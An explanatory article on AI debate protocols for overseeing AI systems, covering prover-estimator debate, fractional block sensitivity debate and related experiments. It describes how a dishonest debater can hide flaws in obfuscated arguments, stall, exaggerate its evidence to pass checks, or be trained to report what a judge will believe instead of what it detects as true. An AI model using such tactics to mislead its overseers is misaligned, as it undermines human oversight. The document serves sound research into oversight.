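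Bob loses 0.15 either way. An error of 60 points about the service requires an error of at least 15 points about some server, and he loses four times as much per point in the judge's check as in the consistency check. Lying saves him only 0.0375 in the first step, so he does best by telling the truth.

Now suppose Alice is lying. Her argument has 32 sub-claims, each resting on 32 leaves. Every leaf is necessary, exactly one of the 1,024 is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong, so he gives it a probability of 0% and Alice gets nothing in the first step. He then says that exactly one of the 32 sub-claims is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This is consistent with his 0%, so Alice gets nothing from the consistency check either.

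Alice picks a sub-claim that Bob has given a probability of 31/32 and splits it into leaves. Bob gives each leaf a 1,023/1,024 chance of being true. If Alice says this is too low, she gains 1/1,024 when the leaf is true, which it nearly always is, and loses 1,023/1,024 when it is false. Her gains and losses average to zero, and she does no better by saying "too high", so Bob can keep her from gaining on average without finding the flaw.

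He needs to be able to make one probability depend on another. If he had given each sub-claim a probability of 31/32, independently of the rest, all 32 would have come out true in 36% of draws. Alice could then have said that his 0% was too low and gained from the inconsistency.

### The error in the 2025 preprint

That freedom also caused the mistake in the first version of the paper. The theorem about honest provers requires a stable argument. The preprint defined stability by changes in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each sub-claim given that the earlier ones are true. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities, meaning the overall probability of each sub-claim. Chen, Li and Xun, three of its authors, found and fixed the error.

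If every conditional probability has to stay within 15 points of the truth, Bob can give the service at most a 34% chance of failing. If only the marginal probabilities have to, he can raise that to 60% by treating failures as if they came in pairs. The conditional definition doesn't cover this strategy, because once Bob has said that one server is down, he gives some other server a much higher chance of being down too. An argument can therefore look more stable under the old, conditional definition than it really is.

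Alice is still paid for matching Bob's first estimate, for predicting the direction of each inconsistency, and for predicting the direction of his error in front of the judge, but the payments grow at a different rate. The corrected proofs multiply them by ρ at each step. The formula used with the old definition multiplied them by 4/(ε(1 − ρ)), where ε was the size of error the argument had to tolerate and ρ was a fraction below 1. With ε at 0.1 and ρ at one half, each payment was 80 times the one before.

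### Why lying earns almost nothing

In the example with 1,024 leaves, Bob could see that all the leaves were equally suspect. A dishonest prover can also choose sub-claims whose difficulty is less obvious. The soundness proof covers these cases by showing that Bob only needs probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, even if they are incorrect.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this precise with tests. A test is any modest calculation that takes a question, Bob's probabilities and a list of answers to the sub-claims, and can also use Alice's strategy. Bob's probabilities pass a test if its average result is nearly the same for the true answers as for answers drawn at random from his probabilities. Alice's reward in each round is such a test. If she could regularly predict the direction of Bob's errors, her predictions would distinguish his probabilities from the truth.

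The proof constructs suitable probabilities in steps.

1. Start by treating every combination of answers as equally likely.
2. Look for a test that distinguishes the current probabilities from the truth by more than a small amount δ.
3. Adjust the probabilities to reduce the difference that this test detects.
4. Repeat until no test succeeds.

The adjustment is a standard method called online gradient descent, and known results limit the number of repetitions it needs. Bob's final strategy consists of these adjustments, each of which uses Alice's strategy. He therefore needs at most a limited multiple of the computation she uses, and he never has to solve the hard problem she has hidden in her argument.

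Adding up the rounds gives a ceiling on what Alice can earn. If she answers a fraction *P* of the questions correctly, her average payoff is less than

*P*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more work. With one split and ρ at 4, an Alice who is always right can earn about 0.0625, one who is right 90% of the time about 0.056, and one who always lies about nothing.

"Comparable cost" depends on η, since halving η roughly quadruples the bound on Bob's work. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a split, because the construction tracks every combination of true and false answers. With eight servers there are 256 combinations, and with 32 sub-claims there would be more than four billion. The paper therefore requires splits of a fixed, small size.

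Nobody can carry out the construction, because its second step compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers. The proof shows that Bob has a good strategy that takes fairly little computation, but training would have to find it. In the comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Jacob Pfau asked Barnes whether she thought this kind of existence result was too weak to matter in practice.

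### Why the truth needs a stable argument

The soundness proof holds for any argument Alice might make, but the completeness proof holds only for stable ones. Suppose the service has 1,000 working servers and no spares, so a single failure would bring it down, and the payments are still the ones designed for a ρ of 4.

Bob can now lie with little loss. He gives the service a 0% chance of staying up and says that exactly one server is down, though he doesn't know which. He therefore gives each server a 99.9% chance of working. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gets nothing until the last step, where she picks a server, the judge finds that it works, and she gets 0.001. If Bob had been honest, he would have given her 0.0625.

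If one of the 1,000 servers is down and nobody knows which, Alice's claim is false and her average payoff is zero. Bob says exactly the same things whether or not a server is down. The judge finds a working server 99.9% of the time if one is down and every time if none is.

Raising ρ to 1,000 would restore the honest prover's advantage, but her guaranteed payoff would fall to one millionth. Bob would have to keep his margin η well below that to stop a lying Alice from earning as much, and his work grows as 1/η². The choice of payments therefore determines how fragile Alice's argument can be.

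The completeness proof works for any number of splits if the payoffs are set to suit the argument. Alice answers every sub-claim correctly and always picks the one where Bob's marginal probability is furthest from the truth. Bob can admit the truth early, or he can keep his story consistent and pass a smaller error down to the next level, where the penalty per unit of error is ρ times as large. An error can shrink by at most a factor of ρ at each level, so postponing the admission never reduces his penalty. The proof also requires that Alice can answer her own sub-claims, since otherwise she wouldn't know which of Bob's probabilities to attack.

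Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false, because it can't distinguish them. But Alice needs only one stable argument for a true answer, and because unstable ones lose on average, training should push her to look for a stable one. The paper proves that one exists whenever enough independent evidence supports each of the judge's verdicts.

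When no stable argument exists and Bob plays well, Alice earns almost nothing whether she lies or tells the truth, so training gives her little reason to prefer either. A developer would have a warning, because Alice's average payoff would fall below a known threshold. The warning depends on Bob being well trained, since a weak Bob would let Alice's payoff rise even if she lied.

### Averages and the order of moves

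The guarantee is only that Alice's payoffs over many questions will favour honesty, so her payoff in a single debate doesn't settle the question being debated. Suppose Bob gives a probability of 10% to each of 100 similar claims, of which 10 are true. His estimates are right on average, but they are 90 percentage points too low for the true claims. If Alice can't tell which claims are true, she can't use his errors to raise her payoff, and the guarantee holds. But someone who needed to know whether one particular claim was true would have learned very little.

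Li and colleagues, whose paper shares four authors with the corrected one, count this as a limitation. Another limitation they list is that the proof that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's gain close to zero takes her strategy as fixed and builds his from it. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best reply. Bob has no single strategy that works against every Alice. If she changes how she picks sub-claims, probabilities that used to fool her may no longer do so.

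In practice, both debaters change during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against a Bob who has adapted to her. Li and colleagues argue that training is much more stable when honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, a condition that prover-estimator debate does not guarantee.

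### Whether it solves the original problem

Barnes called the technical work impressive, but commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title "a bit misleading" and did not think the protocol solved the examples in her 2020 post with Christiano.

In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob can defeat the dishonest search for factors by spreading his doubt over the intervals. But the honest debater still has to establish that the number is composite, and the proof behind its primality test needs every step to be right. Suppose the proof has 1,024 steps and the debater halves it ten times. Each half is necessary, so ρ is 2 at every split, and the honest debater's guaranteed payoff is 1/2,048. Doubling the length of the proof halves the payoff. The protocol therefore makes it no easier to establish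 a long proof of this kind, even though the debaters could find any mistake in it.

Barnes read the 2025 definition as requiring the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its sub-claims. That excludes every argument in which errors accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each split, so short proofs of this kind can now qualify. Long ones qualify only formally, because the reward for honesty becomes too small to train on. Barnes thought the key factor was how quickly a debate produces evidence about who is lying, which depends on both the argument's size and its stability.

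### Training language models on the protocol

Guan and Hou, in a paper for a 2026 AAAI symposium, tried the protocol on language models and found that the models learned almost nothing. Each debate was about whether a proposed answer to a question from QuALITY was correct. QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator started as the same one-billion-parameter Llama model. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the judge at the leaves.

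Training lasted for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per claim in each round. The estimator learned in every round and the prover only in every fifth, to imitate a leader and a follower. The prover learned by reinforcement from its debate rewards, while the estimator learned by minimising its Brier score, the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0.

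The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend, and its Brier score fluctuated. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's measured distance from the original model stayed almost flat, so an untrained prover would probably have done about as well. Models with three and eight billion parameters didn't clearly improve either, and their provers' rewards stayed near zero. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

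A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model suggests what went wrong. The prover's first sub-claim did not represent the original claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou diagnose a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn from them in practice. In their account, incoherent sub-claims made the judge's verdicts noisy, which kept the estimator from becoming well calibrated, and a badly calibrated estimator gave the prover nothing useful to learn from. They call the failure structural, not merely a matter of scale.

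The experiment doesn't establish much. When a model can't split a claim into relevant parts, its debates don't test whether the rewards favour honest splits. Even the largest model was far weaker than the systems that debate is meant to supervise. The debates were also shallow, and the researchers neither built arguments with hidden flaws nor measured obfuscation. They acknowledge these limits and say the results do not refute the protocol.

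The estimator's training also differed from the theory. It learned from the judge models' verdicts on sub-claims, whereas in the theory its reward is the negative of the prover's, and the judge rules only on the leaf at the end. The difference matters for obfuscated arguments because the verdicts are available only when a judge can settle those sub-claims.

For future work, Guan and Hou propose first making the judge's verdicts reliable, then training the estimator alone until it is well calibrated, and only then training both debaters together. They would wait to run tests with deep arguments and hidden flaws until that training was stable.

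## A debate protocol in which the objection is settled by calculation

Prover-estimator debate does without the complexity objection, but Li and colleagues' protocol, fractional block sensitivity debate, keeps it and settles it by arithmetic. Alice again makes the arguments, and Bob wins at once if he can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her sub-claims. The sensitivity depends only on Alice's answers and a rule for combining them that everyone accepted before the debate, so the judge doesn't have to estimate what the debaters could have found.

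### The rules of the debate

The parties first fix the combining rule, the number of splits *d* and a threshold ρ. The combining rule turns the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the claim. For example, it might return "yes" when every sub-claim is true, or when most are. The debate then goes as follows.

1. Alice answers the question with "yes" or "no".
2. She splits the claim into sub-claims and answers each one. If the combining rule, applied to her answers, doesn't return the answer she is defending, she loses.
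3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation. Alice now has to defend her answer to it, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
5. After *d* splits, the human judges the one sub-claim that remains. Alice wins if the human agrees with her answer.

### Fractional block sensitivity

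A set of sub-claims is a *sensitive block* if reversing Alice's answers to all of them, and to no others, would reverse her conclusion. If her conclusion is wrong, the sub-claims she answered wrongly must form a sensitive block, because correcting those answers produces the right conclusion. The sensitive blocks are therefore all the possible sets of wrong answers that would make her conclusion wrong.

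Fractional block sensitivity is the solution of a linear program, a problem in which one makes a total as large or as small as possible within linear limits. Give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of zero or more. Then

maximise the sum of all *w*(*B*), where for each sub-claim the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1.

The value is high when there are many blocks that hardly overlap, so that an error could be in many different places.

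A second program, called the dual, puts weights on the sub-claims instead. Give each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*(*i*) of zero or more. Then

minimise the sum of all *t*(*i*), where the weights inside each sensitive block add up to at least 1.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing the blocks and the second as hitting them. The two programs have the same value, by a standard theorem about linear programs. Bob solves the second program and picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight.

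The two programs describe a game of hide-and-seek in which a liar hides errors in one of the sensitive blocks and an inspector opens one sub-claim. If the value is 4, the liar can choose the block at random so that no sub-claim is false more than a quarter of the time, and the inspector can choose sub-claims so that the chance of opening a false one is at least a quarter, wherever the errors are.

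Suppose Alice claims that a parcel arrived on Monday, because the courier's log is genuine and at least one of two neighbours saw the delivery. She says both did. Her conclusion fails if the log is forged or if both neighbours are wrong. The packing program gives weight 1 to the block containing only the log and weight 1 to the block containing both neighbours, so the value is 2. In the dual, the log gets 1 and each neighbour gets one half. Bob therefore checks the log half the time and each neighbour a quarter of the time. If he chose one of the three sub-claims with equal probability, he would catch a forged log only a third of the time.

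The measure predates its use in debate. Kulkarni and Tal (2016) explain in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* that it is within a constant factor of randomised certificate complexity. This is roughly the number of items someone has to look up at random to check a proof from an untrusted source.

### Ninety-nine papers

Li and colleagues use the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. The agent claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everybody has agreed to accept this claim if most of the published papers on the matter are correct and support the assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers, so Alice needs at least 50 such papers.

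If Alice says that 66 papers (two thirds) support the assumption, her conclusion fails only if at least 17 of those 66 don't support it. In the dual, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get a weight of zero, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues get exactly 4 because they work with fractions of a large literature. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her claim about a paper drawn at random from the 66 is false at least 26% of the time.

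If she says that 50 papers support it, each paper is a sensitive block by itself, so the value is 50, and a random draw may find the error only 2% of the time.

An argument that needs all *n* of its steps has a value of *n* for the same reason. In the RSA-2048 debate, the dishonest debater splits the range into a million intervals and says that none contains a factor, so the value is a million.

The value depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule. Suppose she says that a proof of *n* steps fails because step 37 is false and the others are true. Only a correction to step 37 would fix the proof, so the value is 1, and Bob pursues that step. The objection is therefore no threat to a debater who can name the false step.

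### A debate with three splits

Suppose only 49 papers support the assumption, but Alice says that 66 do. Her answers are consistent with a majority, and the value of 3.9 is below a threshold of 4, so Bob can't object. He draws one of the 66 papers. With probability 17/66, she lied about that paper and must now defend a false sub-claim. She splits it into 99 pieces of evidence about the paper, again combined by majority, and says that 66 are in her favour. Bob draws one of those, and after one more split the human judges a single small claim.

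If Bob draws a paper that supports the assumption, Alice can tell the truth from then on and win. She therefore gets away with the lie in most debates, but the proof gives a lower bound on her risk.

1. Alice starts by defending a wrong answer.
2. When she splits it, the sub-claims she answers wrongly form a sensitive block. There must be at least one, because correct answers would have produced the correct conclusion.
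3. Bob's weights inside that block add up to at least 1, and all his weights together add up to at most ρ. His draw therefore lands in the block with probability of at least 1/ρ.
4. If it does, Alice is again defending a wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies to the next split.
5. After *d* splits, she is still defending a wrong answer with probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. The human then disagrees with her and she loses.

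If she fails one of the checks along the way, she loses sooner. The proof makes no assumption about how she chooses her lies, and it still holds when many papers share an error. If all 66 papers rely on the same forged data, all of them are false, so Bob is certain to draw a false one.

With ρ at 4 and three splits, the chance of catching a liar in one debate is at least 1 in 64. One debate is weak evidence, so the parties repeat it. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. A liar's chance of surviving *k* debates is at most (63/64)ᵏ, which falls below 1% at 293 debates. The human then answers 293 small questions. Splitting three times into 99 parts produces 970,299 leaves, so checking them all would take more than 3,000 times as many questions.

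The saving grows with the size of the argument. When every claim has 99 sub-claims and the threshold is 4, the number of debates needed grows roughly as the number of leaves to the power 0.3.

### Why a groundless objection fails

Bob's objection in this protocol is a statement about a number, which anyone who has Alice's answers and the combining rule can recalculate. In other forms of debate, the judge can't inspect an objector's doubts.

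The two linear programs also give each debater a way to prove its side. If Alice says that 50 papers support her, Bob can list each of the 50 as its own block, with a weight of 1. The judge confirms that reversing each block changes the majority and that the weights add up to 50. Bob never needs to list more blocks than there are sub-claims, so with 99 sub-claims the judge applies the combining rule at most 99 times. If Alice says that 66 papers support her, the weights in such a list can't add up to more than 66/17. She can show this by giving each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and noting that changing the majority requires reversing at least 17 of them.

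An honest Alice therefore wins whatever Bob does, as long as she has an argument that stays below the threshold at every split and she can answer all its sub-claims. With three splits into 99 sub-claims each, she has to answer 297 per debate. If her answer is wrong, Bob will catch her over enough debates whatever she does. In this sense, Li and colleagues call honesty a *dominant strategy* for both debaters. Their guarantee applies to each question, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average and for a Bob who has adapted to Alice.

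Bob doesn't have to know whether any sub-claim is true. Li and colleagues contrast this with the 2018 theory of debate, in which he has to identify the flawed sub-claim. If the combining rule is simple, a short computer program could take Bob's place.

If Bob knows where the flaw is, he can win every debate by going straight to it, instead of winning one in 64 by drawing at random. The prescribed random draw is enough for an honest Bob to win in the end, but it isn't always the fastest way.

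Alice also doesn't always have an incentive to be honest. Suppose exactly 50 papers support the assumption. If she says so, she loses to the objection, although her conclusion is true. If she exaggerates and says 66, she gets past the objection, but 16 of her answers are false. Bob draws one of the false answers 24% of the time, and she then has at least a 1 in 16 chance of losing over the remaining two splits. Over 293 debates, the probability that he catches her at least once is about 99%. In any one debate, though, exaggerating is still better for her than a certain loss, so a developer who trained models on the results of single debates would reward the exaggeration nearly every time.

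### Setting the threshold

The threshold ρ determines how fragile an argument Alice can use and how many debates it takes to catch her if she is lying. The numbers for three splits are as follows.

| ρ | Supporting papers Alice needs, out of 99 | Most necessary steps in one split | Minimum chance of catching a false answer in one debate | Debates needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 2 | 1 in 8 | 35 |
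| 4 | 66 | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| 10 | 55 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |

With ρ at 50, Alice can defend even the narrowest majority, but the parties need more than half as many debates as there are leaves. Li and colleagues describe the choice of ρ as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and limiting the computation needed to verify them.

The number of splits matters as much as the threshold. The obfuscated argument with 1,024 necessary leaves has a value of 1,024 if Alice lays it all out at once. If she halves it ten times, each split has a value of only 2, and Bob can't object even under the strictest threshold in the table. He then catches her in one debate out of 1,024. The parties would need 4,714 debates to be 99% sure of catching her, so they would do better to check all 1,024 leaves.

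So the objection stops this argument only if the number of splits is also limited. With three splits and a threshold of 4, an argument in which every leaf is necessary can have at most 64 leaves. A developer who allowed ten splits at the same threshold would need about 4.8 million debates for the same assurance.

### When the human makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier formal work on debate treats human judgements as defining what is correct, whereas a real person may make mistakes when checking. Li and colleagues also treat the human's judgement as the truth, and their rule that one loss is enough depends on this assumption.

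Suppose the human misjudges 1% of leaves at random. An honest Alice then gets through 293 debates without a loss only about 5% of the time. The parties could instead tolerate a few losses and compare loss rates. An honest Alice would lose 1% of debates and a liar at least 2.5%, and it takes roughly 1,500 debates to tell these rates apart with 99% reliability, whether Alice is honest or lying.

Because the human can make mistakes, it also matters who draws the sub-claim. If Bob draws it, a dishonest Bob can ignore the prescribed probabilities and steer every debate towards a leaf he expects the human to misjudge. The judge can prevent this by making the draw, since the probabilities come from a calculation anyone can repeat. But an honest Bob who knows where the flaw is can then no longer go straight to it.

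### Why no similar protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of human judgements. They combine an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker, show it Alice's whole tree, and let it question her as much as it likes. Suppose every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. A checker that is wrong with a probability of at most ε, whether the conclusion is true or false, must then ask for at least

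(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

human judgements. With ρ at 4, three splits and an error of 1%, that is 63. The protocol uses 293, or about 4.7 times as many, and this ratio stays about the same for larger trees.

The proof compares two situations that look almost identical to the checker.

1. In one situation, Alice's conclusion is true. Note how likely the checker is to ask about each leaf. If it asks *m* questions at most, these probabilities add up to at most *m*.
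2. The sensitivities of the splits multiply, so the tree as a whole has a value of at least ρᵈ. By the hide-and-seek reasoning, there is some set of leaves that would overturn the conclusion and whose probabilities add up to at most *m*/ρᵈ.
3. In the other situation, the human gives the opposite judgement on exactly those leaves, and the conclusion is false. Alice behaves as before.
4. The checker can notice a difference only by asking about one of those leaves. If *m* is much smaller than ρᵈ, it almost never does, so it gives the same verdict in both situations and is wrong in one of them.

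The proof assumes that human judgement is a black box, so the checker can learn what the human thinks about a leaf only by asking about that leaf. In step 3, any set of judgements could be reversed while all the others stay the same. Real judgements are more regular, and someone who knows how a person judged 50 papers by the same research group can often predict the verdict on the next one. A debater with such knowledge may need fewer questions than the bound implies.

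The leaves must also all be different questions, because if they were all the same, one answer would settle the whole tree. The proof takes Alice's tree as given, so it doesn't rule out a sturdier argument for the same conclusion.

The bound counts Bob's questions together with the judge's, so it sets no minimum on the human's work during the debate itself. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted only what the judge reads. Li and colleagues note that an older protocol, doubly-efficient debate, could reduce the human's part here to a single question. The debaters would then have to work through the entire tree, which Li and colleagues consider infeasible in most cases. It might be feasible for 970,299 leaves if Bob could predict the human's judgements well enough to find the flaw himself.

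A protocol could also avoid the bound if the judgements had some structure. Chen and colleagues consider answers that follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula whose values at some points determine its values everywhere else. A verifier then needs only one query and no second debater, provided the party making the claim has limited computing power. They suggest one could convert a database into this form. Nobody knows how to do the same for human judgement. Li and colleagues think it implausible that classical methods of this kind would carry over, because one would need to "read the code" behind a person's judgements.

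They leave open whether a protocol could instead use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Barnes had a similar hope for protocols that establish whether the debaters would have found a flaw.

### How well the calculation matches the original objection

The original objection was that neither debater could find a flaw in the argument if there was one. Fractional block sensitivity measures the narrower difficulty of finding a few errors when the inspector knows only the argument's structure.

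Length doesn't count against an argument. The tree with 970,299 leaves is acceptable as long as two thirds of the sub-claims support the conclusion at each split. Unfamiliar concepts don't count against an argument either, because the calculation uses only the pattern of "yes" and "no" answers.

An argument can also fail the test even if the debaters could find any mistake in it. For example, Bob can defeat a long calculation in which every step matters just by pointing out how many necessary steps it has. The protocol is therefore close to the more cautious standard that Barnes and Christiano described, under which the judge trusts only arguments whose flaws random checks would find.

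The calculation can also miss a claim that nobody can check. If Alice says that a certain hash puzzle has no solution and offers this as a leaf, without splitting it into smaller claims, Bob has no sensitivity to calculate. The protocol assumes that the human can judge every leaf. If the parties enforce that assumption, Alice has to split her claim into smaller ones about groups of possible solutions, and then Bob's objection succeeds. But somebody still has to decide which claims are simple enough to be leaves, and the calculation doesn't help with that.

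The protocol also depends on a valid combining rule, meaning one for which correct answers to the sub-claims always give the correct answer to the claim. Li and colleagues require that a human can easily verify this. Verification is simple for a logical proof. For the statistical assumption, the human has to accept that a majority of correct, supportive papers justifies it. If most papers in the field tested the assumption only on small samples, all of Alice's answers could be right and her conclusion still wrong, and neither the objection nor the random draws would reveal the error.

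The parties must therefore agree on the rule before they know which side it favours. If Alice could choose it during the debate, she could present a chain of necessary steps as a majority vote and make a fragile argument look robust.

### The cost of the calculation

For a majority vote, the calculation takes one division. If *s* of 99 papers support the claim and *s* is at least 50, the value is *s*/(*s* − 49). The calculation is just as easy for a rule that requires every sub-claim to be true.

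More complicated rules can make the linear program enormous, because it has one limit for every sensitive block. Ninety-nine sub-claims have about 6 × 10²⁹ possible subsets, far too many to list. Aaronson's *Algorithms for Boolean Function Query Properties* gives a faster method for a related measure, block sensitivity, which counts only whole blocks that don't overlap. For *n* sub-claims, its running time still grows slightly faster than the 2.3rd power of 2ⁿ, which makes it practical for ten sub-claims but infeasible for 99.

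Bob doesn't always have to list the blocks, because he can confirm that a set of weights solves the dual by finding the lightest sensitive block and checking that it weighs at least 1. When all the weights are equal, this means finding the smallest number of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* to find out how hard it is to explain an automated decision, for example by telling someone whose paper was rejected the fewest changes that would have got it accepted.

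They found that a computer can solve the problem efficiently for weighted votes and for a class of decision diagrams that includes decision trees. The problem is NP-complete for neural networks with at least one hidden layer, so no known method is fast in every case. If the parties used a neural network to combine the sub-claims, Bob might be unable to tell whether Alice's argument was too fragile.

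Bob could still prove a justified objection with a short list of blocks, if he can find one. Alice may have no comparably short proof that her argument is robust, because she has to rule out every light block. If the judge requires Bob to produce the list, groundless objections still fail, but some fragile arguments will get through. Bob would also lack the right probabilities for his random draw, so the guarantee of catching a false answer with probability 1/ρᵈ would no longer hold. If Alice has to prove robustness instead, she may lose even when her argument is robust.

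The parties can avoid this by allowing only votes, thresholds and small decision trees as combining rules. Li and colleagues assume a "rather simple and efficient algorithm", but a rule that is quick to apply, such as a neural network, can have a sensitivity that is hard to calculate. The parties therefore have to check that they can calculate a rule's sensitivity before they adopt it.

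## Whether honest debaters can still win when the truth needs a long argument

An honest debater can lose to a complexity objection even when its answer is true. In fractional block sensitivity debate, this happens whenever every argument it can find for the answer is too fragile. Any other version of the rule has the same problem if the judge judges complexity by fragility.

A sturdy argument helps an honest debater only if the debater can answer its sub-claims. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving pointed out that sturdy arguments are easy to construct in theory. Algebra offers ways to rewrite a problem so that the evidence for its answer spreads over an enormous number of points, and a few errors no longer matter. But a debater usually can't compute the values at those points, so it couldn't answer its own sub-claims.

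### Which true answers lose

The clearest case where an honest debater can lose is a long proof that needs every step, as Barnes pointed out. With three splits and a threshold of 4, Li and colleagues' protocol accepts up to 64 necessary steps. An honest debater with a longer proof loses, even if the judge could follow any single step and the debaters could find any mistake.

Barnes also used Christiano's example of unsupervised translation. Suppose nobody speaks both English and a certain foreign language, and a model has read millions of pages in each but never the same text in both. The model might still work out that a foreign word means "river", because it often appears near the words for boats, fish and bridges.

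To defend this translation in a debate, the model would have to break it into claims that a judge can check. Suppose 10,000 sentences contain the word, and each multiplies the odds of "river" over the best alternative by 1.001. Together they favour "river" by about 22,000 to 1, but any single sentence provides almost no evidence. The judge also can't confirm that a sentence favours "river" without knowing what its other words mean, and the model learned those words from the same kind of evidence. A wrong but self-consistent dictionary might look just as good on any single claim the judge checks.

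This argument is robust, since it would still favour "river" by about 20,000 to 1 if a hundred of the sentences were removed. It fails because the judge can't settle the individual claims at which the debate ends. Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways of knowing things, reasoning step by step and generalising from data. Debate can directly check only the first kind.

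### A model in which one side needs more time

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses a simple model to show how needing a long argument puts an honest debater at a disadvantage. In the model, the world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Both debaters can see all the features, while the judge sees none at first but knows how likely each value is. In each round, each debater reveals one feature. The model leaves out lying about a feature because an opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it.

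After N rounds, the judge calculates the probability of the answer from the revealed features. The closer a debater's answer is to that probability, compared with its opponent's, the better it scores.

Kovařík and Carey call some questions unfair because one side needs a longer argument. Suppose the question is whether the first K features are all 1, where each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and all K are in fact 1. The honest debater answers "yes" and has to reveal all K, while its opponent answers "no" and only has to talk about other features. After the honest debater has revealed N of the K features, the judge's probability for "yes" is (1/2)^(K − N).

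The table shows the results for ten features. The last column shows the results if the opponent objects that the case for "yes" has ten necessary parts, and the judge upholds the objection and gives no verdict.

| Rounds | Judge's final probability for "yes" | Honest debater's score without the objection | With the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | −0.94 | 0 |
| 9 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

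If the default is no verdict, allowing the objection means the honest debater no longer loses a short debate but also no longer wins a long one. If the objector's answer wins by default, the honest debater scores −1 however long the debate is.

Kovařík and Carey prove that N rounds are enough for any question that depends on at most N features. If the question depends on N + 1 features, the error can reach its maximum. The debaters choose their own answers, and in the five-round debate both do best by answering "3%". Training on such debates would teach a model to report the answer the judge will end up believing, even when the model can detect that this answer is wrong.

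The objection is unjustified in this model because both debaters can see every feature. If one of the ten features were 0, the opponent could reveal it and reduce the judge's probability to zero in one move. Kovařík and Carey's judge, however, treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. A judge who knew what the debaters could see would take the opponent's failure to reveal a 0 as proof that there was none, and would answer "yes" after one round. If that judge upheld the objection, they would give up this inference, and the honest debater would again need all ten rounds.

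If the debaters could see the features only by looking them up one at a time, the opponent's silence would mean much less and the objection could be justified, even though the ten-part argument would be the same.

In the model, the dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem, which forces the honest one to spend a round revealing an equally unlikely fix. In a worse version, each problem takes several rounds to explain away. A debater could stall with complexity objections in the same way if it could raise one against every sub-claim and each took longer to answer than to make.

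### Replacing a chain with independent evidence

Honest debaters do much better in another version of the model, where each feature is an independent piece of evidence. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. The honest debater has ten pieces of evidence that each triple the odds of the true answer, and its opponent has four that each cut the odds to a third. The odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the true answer after five rounds and 729 to 1 after ten, so a judge who stops early is less certain but still favours the true answer.

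Honest debaters can't always win when the truth needs a long argument. If the truth rests on a hundred weak pieces of evidence and the false answer on three strong ones, a short debate will favour the false answer. The translation example has this problem too.

A debater might therefore try to turn a chain of necessary steps into many independent pieces of evidence. In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts by using several copies of each part and taking a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply a simplified version of this method to arguments in a 2025 preprint. The debater collects several pieces of evidence for each sub-claim, and the sub-claim counts as true if most of them support it.

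Suppose a claim has ten necessary sub-claims, all true, and a dishonest estimator doubts every piece of evidence by 5 percentage points. Under the preprint's main theorem, the argument is stable only if the resulting doubt about the conclusion is less than half of that, or 2.5 points. The results below assume that the pieces of evidence fail independently.

| Pieces of evidence per sub-claim | Probability that a sub-claim holds | Probability that the conclusion holds |
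|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 93% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 98.8% |

Five pieces of evidence are enough here. But the debater has to repeat the vote at every level of the argument, with fresh evidence each time, so that errors don't build up on the way to the top. With three levels, each original judgement needs 5³, or 125, independent pieces of evidence, so an argument with 1,000 leaves needs 125,000.

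The method breaks down if the estimator can claim that pieces of evidence fail together. Three of the five pieces for one sub-claim have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. The estimator can keep its doubt about each piece at 5 points but claim that whenever one is wrong, two others for the same sub-claim are too. This can lower the conclusion's probability by up to 83 points, compared with at most 50 when each sub-claim has only one piece of evidence.

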